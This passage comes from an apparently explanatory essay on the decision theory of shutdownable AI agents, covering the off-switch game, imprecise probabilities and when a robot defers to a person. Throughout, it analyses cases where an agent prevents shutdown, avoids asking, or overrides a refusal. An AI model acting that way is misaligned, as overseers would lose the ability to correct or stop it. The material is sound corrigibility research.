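Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule from Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), works in this way. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction avoids both the losses its preferences would force on it and those they merely permit. The proofs assume exact probabilities and incomplete preferences, so they apply most directly to the torn guest. They also cover the stocking offers,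 because the assistant learns nothing between offers and each value of *p* can serve as a separate utility function.

Petersen was defending Thornley's proposal for AI agents that let people shut them down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley showed that an agent which plans by backward induction will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between outcomes that differ in when it shuts down. (Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks.)

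The worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences won't keep them. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such preferences lead agents to choose strategies that are worse than others available. An agent can avoid this by letting each choice restrict the next, but it might then end up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices, and proves that in certain cases where new options surprise the agent, there is a permanent limit on how far it can move towards acting this way.

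In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic replied that the agent just completes its preferences at the start. It picks a plan and then behaves as if it preferred that plan's outcome, which might include keeping people away from the shutdown button. Petersen answered that the choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the agent could pick differently if it faced the same menu again. But he agreed that this freedom isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions for that. The critic's point isn't a problem for an assistant serving drinks, since the guest only needs it to finish what it started.

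### Is a permitted loss irrational?

Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. In a passage Elga quotes, Levi denied that an agent must judge two separate decisions by the same distribution. Elga admits he has no further argument on this point. He asks readers to imagine someone who turns down both bets and to agree that something has gone wrong.

When an assistant chooses, the guest bears the loss, so how often the loss happens matters more than whether it is irrational. That depends on how the assistant chooses when its rule allows more than one option. The table gives the expected result for four procedures. Each procedure's expected result is the same at every *p*.

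| How the assistant settles open choices | Stocking offers | Closed box |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Keeps the status quo (no stock, or water) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Looks ahead, then takes the action with the best worst case | 5 | 0.4 |
| Chooses the plan with the best worst case and follows it | 5 | 0.5 |

Keeping the status quo passed the sweetening test, but here it guarantees the loss that maximality and E-admissibility only allow. Choosing the option with the best worst case at each step, as in Levi's security test, makes the assistant serve water from the box, as Gamma-maximin does. Only the assistant that follows a plan gets the full value in both problems.

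## Will an agent with imprecise probabilities still ask the person?

An assistant that can ask the guest what she wants seldom has to guess. But asking is also an action, so the assistant decides whether to ask her by the same rule it uses to choose her drink. This matters more when a person needs to be able to switch a machine off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action and doesn't know what it is worth to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, the robot's expected gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

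$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could be above or below zero.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Rob should ask even if it is 90 per cent sure that she will like the hotel. With values from −10 to 90 equally likely, asking is worth 40.5 and booking is worth 40.

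The argument requires that the human's decision depend on *U*. If the robot switched off at random, waiting could never be better than both of the other options. The robot must also be uncertain about *U*, because a robot that is sure of *U* has no reason to wait for someone who might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

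A developer could make a robot wait more often by giving it more uncertainty than its evidence warrants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty is exactly what Bayes' theorem implies, and that the loss from exaggerating it grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can make one of several observations *o* before it chooses an action *a*, and observing costs nothing. Good proved that

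$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a EU(a\mid o)\;\ge\;\max_a EU(a)$$

The left side is what the agent expects to get if it looks first and then does whatever is best, and the right side is what it expects to get if it chooses now. The inequality holds because the agent could always look and then do what it would have done anyway.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, one holding only black marbles and the other only white. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Without more information, the bet is worth 1 on average. An agent that first learns which urn it is will bet only if it's the black one, and so can expect 1.5 on average. Evidence is "free" if learning it doesn't change what the outcomes are worth to the agent. Hearing how a novel ends isn't free for someone still reading it.

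Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem. Neth argues that an AI agent may not meet these conditions, so a guarantee of deference that depends on them is weak. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and if an agent thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly, maximising expected utility will require it to refuse free information in some decisions. Neth also gives the example of an agent with imprecise probabilities.

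Neth grants that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to a decision rule such as maximising expected utility. The argument therefore applies to agents that developers build to follow such a rule, but it does not establish which agents those will be.

### Paying not to look

The closed box from earlier shows how imprecise probabilities can make an agent avoid information. Handing over the box unopened is worth 0.5, but a Gamma-maximin assistant that looks inside will serve water, worth 0.4. An assistant that foresees this would give up as much as 0.1 of the guest's utility to avoid looking.

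Bradley and Steele describe a similar case in which ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each urn, in an unknown way. A coin again picks the urn. Before the agent learns which urn was picked, the probability of drawing black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Afterwards the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3, and a Gamma-maximin agent refuses it. The agent would therefore pay almost 1, the bet's whole value, to avoid learning which urn was picked. Bradley and Steele credit earlier examples of this kind to Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008) and to Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*.

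In these examples, dilation makes the agent less sure of its bet whatever it learns. But the examples don't by themselves show that an imprecise agent will avoid asking the guest a question, because her answer, unlike the contents of the box, normally gives information about her taste.

### A person who never errs

If the human in the off-switch game always judges correctly, deferring gives her the larger of *U* and 0 in every state. Its expected value is therefore at least as high as that of acting or switching off under every probability distribution, and so is its lower expectation. Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility therefore all allow the robot to defer.

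This remains true if the robot can choose again after hearing her answer. Her approval rules out every state in which the action would harm her, and her refusal rules out every state in which it would help. Either way, the robot learns which option is better, however imprecise its probabilities were beforehand. Imprecision alone therefore does not stop the robot from deferring.

Imprecision can, however, remove the robot's reason to ask. Suppose an action will gain or lose the person 1, and the robot has the vacuous credal set. If the robot asks, at worst she refuses, which is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. So if asking itself reduces the outcome's value even slightly, a Gamma-maximin robot does nothing, which doesn't threaten her control but doesn't help her either. A robot with exact and even odds would ask as long as asking reduced the value by less than 0.5.

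Saying that she "never errs" also assumes that she knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI has written code to delete some files. Only the AI knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely.

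| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve when she has the new version and refuse when she has the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The AI therefore sometimes bypasses her even though both players have exact probabilities and reason perfectly.

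Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can make every decision without any loss. But in some games, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes the AI defer less often. An assistant that asks "tea or coffee?" should therefore include anything relevant that only it knows, such as that the milk is off.

### A person who errs at an unknown rate

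People also give wrong answers, so even an agent with exact probabilities may not defer. Neth returns to the Rob who is 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and supposes that her answer is wrong with probability ε. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 per cent, so Rob books without asking. The less confident Rob, whose belief ran from −40 to 60, would still ask if ε were anything up to about 31 per cent.

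Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for any belief about *U* and any pattern of errors. In a simple case, the action gains the person 1 with probability *g* and otherwise loses her 1, and she gives the wrong answer with probability *q* in either case. Acting is worth 2*g* − 1, and deferring is worth

$$g(1-q)-(1-g)\,q=g-q$$

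Deferring is better than doing nothing if *q* is below *g*, and better than acting if *q* is below 1 − *g*. So the robot should defer if the person errs less often than it would by following its own best guess.

If *g* is 0.6, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0.6 − *q*. A robot that puts *q* at exactly 0.3 defers, because deferring is then worth 0.3. If a robot knows only that *q* lies between 0 and 0.6, deferring could be worth as little as 0, so under Gamma-maximin it acts without asking. Maximality and E-admissibility allow either choice, because deferring is better than acting when *q* is below 0.4 and worse when *q* is above it.

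The Gamma-maximin robot still acts if we rule out a person who is wrong more than half the time. With *q* at most 0.5, deferring has a lower expectation of 0.1. Under minimax regret, the robot also acts when *q* can be as high as 0.6, because the largest expected regret is 0.4 for acting and 0.6 for deferring.

Whether the robot still asks depends on what it is ignorant about, as the next table shows. The precise values are *g* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, and the ranges are 0.4 to 0.8 for *g* and 0 to 0.6 for *q*.

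| What the robot is unsure of | Acting | Deferring | Doing nothing | Gamma-maximin | Maximality allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | Defers | Deferring |
| How often she errs (*q*) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 | Acts | Acting, deferring |
| Whether the action is good for her (*g*) | −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 | Defers | Acting, deferring |
| Both | −0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | Does nothing | All three |

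A Gamma-maximin robot asks the person if it is vague only about what she wants. If it is vague only about how well she judges, it overrides her, and if it is vague about both, it gives up. A developer therefore can't make this robot safer just by widening its probability ranges. When *g* is known to be 0.6, the robot defers only if its evidence rules out values of *q* above 0.4.

The robot's doubts mainly affect how it responds to a refusal. If *q* is 0.3, a refusal lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.39, and the robot should stop. If *q* is 0.5, a refusal leaves the probability at 0.6, and acting still looks better than stopping. An approval only supports what the robot would have done anyway. The robot is therefore least willing to rely on her answer when she wants to switch it off.

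The robot could learn *q* from past answers, but this is slow if it never finds out whether its actions were good. With *g* at 0.6, the person approves 60 per cent of proposals if she never errs and 48 per cent if *q* is 0.6. Because the approval rate varies so little, the robot would need more than a thousand proposals to estimate *q* to within 0.15. It could check more quickly by asking her some questions twice. If her errors are independent, two answers disagree 18 per cent of the time when *q* is 0.1 and 42 per cent of the time when it is 0.3. But the robot can't detect a misunderstanding this way if it leads her to the same wrong answer every time.

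#### Must the robot obey the answer?

So far, deferring has meant that the person's answer determines what the agent does. Neth distinguishes this from hearing her answer and then choosing freely. If Good's assumptions hold, an agent never loses by hearing the answer, but it may then ignore it, so Neth calls this willingness to listen "cold comfort". With errors of 2 per cent, for example, the Rob who is 90 per cent sure would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

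A binding answer led Rob not to ask Alice, but it can make asking more attractive to a Gamma-maximin assistant. The earlier assistant with the vacuous credal set has guests who name the wrong drink one time in ten. If the guest's answer is binding, asking has a lower expectation of 0.9. If the assistant may choose again after hearing the answer, it will pour water whatever the guest says, so asking is worth no more than serving water straight away. A developer who wants this assistant to ask should therefore make the answer binding.

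### When does deferring come out best?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about a fallible human's utility. Their later paper extends the analysis to people with several utility functions. In the next table, a "certain" robot knows the person's utilities exactly, and an option is "dominated" if another available option is better.

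| Person | Robot | One utility function | Several utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | Certain | Deferring ties for best | Deferring is never dominated |
| Never errs | Uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is never dominated |
| Sometimes errs | Certain | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is always dominated |
| Sometimes errs | Uncertain | It depends on the numbers | It depends on the case |

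For one utility function, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already given a formula for the last row. If the robot's belief about *U* is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead and π′ is its slope. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow *U*. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the same corrections came at random.

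Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 0.5 more than doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 1. If the person never errs, deferring to her gains about 0.20 compared with acting alone. If she compares the options with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, the gain falls to about 0.08. If the standard deviation of her error is 2, deferring loses about 0.03, so the robot acts alone.

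Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who can't tell two options apart when their values are close, and who then keeps both instead of picking one at random. If the robot knows her utilities, and deciding between the two leaves her worse off, deferring is dominated whenever the options are that close. If each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of the person's utilities never defers, even if that person never errs. They conclude that a person who wants to keep control shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

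For someone with several utility functions, the propositions guarantee less. Forced choices make such a person look error-prone, so a certain robot that learns from them will never defer. Letting her say that two options are incomparable solves this problem, but deferring is then only "never dominated", which means the robot may defer but doesn't have to, much as maximality allows an action without requiring it. Suppose the torn guest has water, which scores 0.4 for sleep and 0.4 for wakefulness, and the assistant could replace it with tea, which scores 1 and 0. Neither drink is better on both scales, so she keeps the water if the assistant defers, but the assistant may also pour the tea without asking.

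Even this weak guarantee can fail if the assistant averages over different guests. Suppose half of all torn guests sleep well after tea. It keeps the other half awake, so for them it scores 0 for sleep and 1 for wakefulness. Each guest would keep her water if the assistant deferred, but pouring tea averages 0.5 on both scales, which beats deferring. An assistant that compares average scores can therefore override every guest, even though the guarantee holds for each guest considered separately.

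The simulations of 1,000 games described earlier tested the case of one utility function and a person who sometimes errs. Among the robots that kept a spread of utility functions, the one with the most exact and slowest method came only slightly closer to the optimal decisions than the others. Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reply to the complaint that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute.

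The robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. This matches the third row of the table, but it isn't separate evidence because the proof already implies it. The simulations also don't test Neth's point about imprecise probabilities. Each robot held at most one distribution, and the model makes the starting distribution and the size of the person's errors common knowledge, so no robot had to decide whether to trust someone whose error rate it didn't know.

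### Is it irrational to avoid evidence?

Bradley and Steele describe a conflict between three claims: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it can be rational to have imprecise probabilities, and every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities allows paying to avoid free evidence. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that permit an agent to avoid evidence from rules that require it. Gamma-maximin sometimes requires it, but they prove that a very permissive rule, a version of maximality for decisions made in stages, never does. They also cite earlier work showing that no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better.

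Under this permissive rule, the assistant may look inside the closed box, but it may also give up 0.05 of the guest's utility to hand the box over unopened. That choice could be reasonable if the assistant expects to serve water after looking. The reply has some force as a defence of the agent's rationality, but it offers less to someone who wants a guarantee that a machine will consult her, because an agent that is permitted to ask may still never do so.

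Molinari (2023) argues in *Trust the Evidence* that imprecise agents respect evidence because they treat their better-informed future selves as experts. An agent with a default action and one alternative can hand the choice to its future self, which keeps the default unless the alternative is better under every updated distribution. Molinari proves that the agent prefers this to taking the default outright whenever there is some chance that its future self will switch. The proof assumes that every distribution in the agent's set gives every possibility a nonzero probability.

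In the closed-box example, the default is to give the guest the box. After looking, neither the box nor water is better under every distribution, so the future self keeps the default and loses nothing. The agent can therefore trust what it will believe after looking and still worry about what it will do when those beliefs don't settle the choice. The defence doesn't cover Gamma-maximin, which makes the future self switch to water without this kind of preference. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of Gamma-maximin may reject this notion of preference, but thinks there are independent reasons to reject the rule.

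A Gamma-maximin assistant can avoid this problem more directly by sticking to its plan. It can always ignore what it sees, so looking can't reduce the lower expectation of its best plan, and it has no reason to give up utility to keep the box closed. It will also ask the guest who errs one time in ten, as long as asking lowers her utility by less than 0.5.

Sticking to a plan doesn't help when the person's error rate is unknown. With *g* at 0.6 and *q* anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the plan with the highest lower expectation is to act whatever the person says. If listening has no drawback, the robot will listen, then carry on even if she refuses. To prevent this, a developer needs evidence that she errs no more than 40 per cent of the time, or an off switch that works whatever the robot concludes about her judgement.
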